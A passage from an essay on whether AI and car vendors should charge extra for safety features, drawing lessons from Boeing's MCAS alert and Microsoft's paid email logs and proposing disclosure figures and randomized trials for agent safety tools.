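A flight-control system called MCAS made a faulty sensor much more dangerous because it acted on the reading from only one sensor. In October 2018, a badly calibrated sensor on a Lion Air plane caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, and 189 people died. An Ethiopian Airlines plane crashed in March 2019 after another false reading, killing 157. Neither plane had the alert, because neither had the optional display.

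Indonesian investigators listed the missing alert as a contributing factor in the Lion Air crash. A different crew had flown the same plane the day before with the same bad sensor and landed safely. If the alert had appeared, that crew could have reported it, and mechanics would have had a good reason to check the sensor. On the Ethiopian flight, the sensor failed just after take-off, so an alert would probably have helped less.

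Afterwards Boeing made the alert work on every plane and offered the display for free. It also changed MCAS to compare both sensors, which mattered far more. US senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal proposed a law to stop manufacturers charging extra for such safety equipment. The same senators asked regulators in 2026 to examine Tesla's crash statistics.

Price played a smaller part in this case than people often think. Boeing never intended to charge for the alert, and an airline that bought the display would still have had a plane with a dangerous design. The more useful lesson for AI vendors is that a free protection that depends on a paid feature can fail for customers on the cheaper plan. The vendor may be slow to repair it, and the customers may never find out.

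The comparison also fails because airlines are expert buyers and aviation regulators approve each type of plane before it flies. Most people who buy a coding agent have neither that expertise nor a regulator's approval to rely on. But a company can replace faulty agent software in hours, while regulators grounded the MAX in the United States for 20 months.

### Microsoft's premium logs

In May 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government began reading emails that Microsoft hosted for other organisations. They had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys, which let them forge the login tokens that give access to an account. They got into the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the American commerce secretary, and took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone.

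The State Department discovered the intrusion in June because it paid for Microsoft's more expensive licence, which logged each time someone opened a message. The department's security staff had written their own rule to look for unusual patterns in these logs. They told Microsoft, which hadn't noticed the intrusion. Customers on cheaper licences didn't have these logs, so they couldn't have found it the same way.

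Senator Ron Wyden compared the arrangement to selling a car and charging extra for seat belts. In July 2023, Microsoft announced that it would give the logs to more customers at no extra cost and keep standard records for 180 days instead of 90. In 2024, a federal review board called the breach preventable and recommended that cloud companies include such logs in their basic service.

This case is closer to AI agents than Boeing's is, because the paid feature was a record of what software had done. Customers without it were exposed to a danger that Microsoft's own mistakes had created, and they had no way to learn about it. The State Department's logs also protected other customers, since Microsoft closed the hole for everyone after the department reported the problem. Customers deciding whether to pay for logs won't count that benefit to others, so too few will buy them.

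But logs only help someone find out what has already happened, such as which agent leaked a company's customer list. They wouldn't stop the leak. Agent 365 also does much more than keep records, so its price isn't just the old charge for logs renamed. And the State Department succeeded partly because its staff had written a good rule, whereas free logs help a company little if nobody reads them.

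### Whether charging for safety pays for more of it

Vendors can reasonably reply that somebody has to pay the people who build these tools, and that a product with its own revenue is less likely to lose its staff in a bad year. A vendor that gives safety away captures little of its value and so has too little reason to invest in it, as Tsoy found for providers that must share the gains with their customers. Charging separately lets the vendor keep more of the gains and learn which tools customers find useful.

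The reply is strongest for tools that save administrators work, such as a single screen for managing 500 agents, which a company with three agents doesn't need and shouldn't have to pay for. It is much weaker for basic records and for checks that prevent harm to outsiders, because a customer who doesn't buy these puts other people at risk too.

Vendors could also pay for safety by raising everyone's price slightly. Suppose a safety tool costs $10 million a year to develop and run, and the vendor has a million users. If a tenth of them buy the tool at $15 a month, the vendor collects $18 million a year, but 900,000 users go without it. Adding 84 cents a month to everyone's price would cover the cost and protect all of them. Running the tool for every user might cost more, but the increase would have to be very large to justify leaving nine in ten unprotected.

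Under the second approach, the vendor earns nothing extra by improving the tool, so it might let the tool stagnate once everybody has it. With a separate price, the vendor earns more from the tool when the basic product feels unsafe, which gives it a reason to postpone improvements that would make the paid tool unnecessary. Neither the Boeing case nor the Microsoft case shows that a company did this deliberately, but in both the company moved the protection into the basic product only after a disaster.

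### What vendors would need to publish

An annual safety budget would help, but a vendor could inflate it by relabelling ordinary engineering as safety work. Narrower figures would be harder to manipulate, such as the hours of independent testing before each release or the number of people who can delay one. If vendors published these figures alongside their revenue from autonomy, readers could see whether safety work grows with that revenue. Tesla's 2026 records would be useful to examine because its subscriptions grew unusually fast after January of that year.

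For driving, the most useful change would be mandatory mileage reporting. Teoh and colleagues want every company to report its miles by month and place, and to separate driverless miles from supervised ones. Regulators could then compare Waymo with Tesla's taxis directly, without reading hundreds of crash descriptions. Tesla could also publish its insurance claims per mile with the system on and off, for the same drivers on the same kinds of road. Because Tesla is the insurer and has paid those claims, they are harder to skew in its favor than a safety report.

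For agents, vendors should publish how many of their customers have each protection and how often serious incidents happen with and without it. Careful companies are more likely to buy protection, so a simple comparison would make the tools look better than they are. A vendor could avoid this bias by giving a paid tool to a random sample of customers for six months. If serious incidents fell among those customers, the vendor and its other customers would know how much the tool helps.
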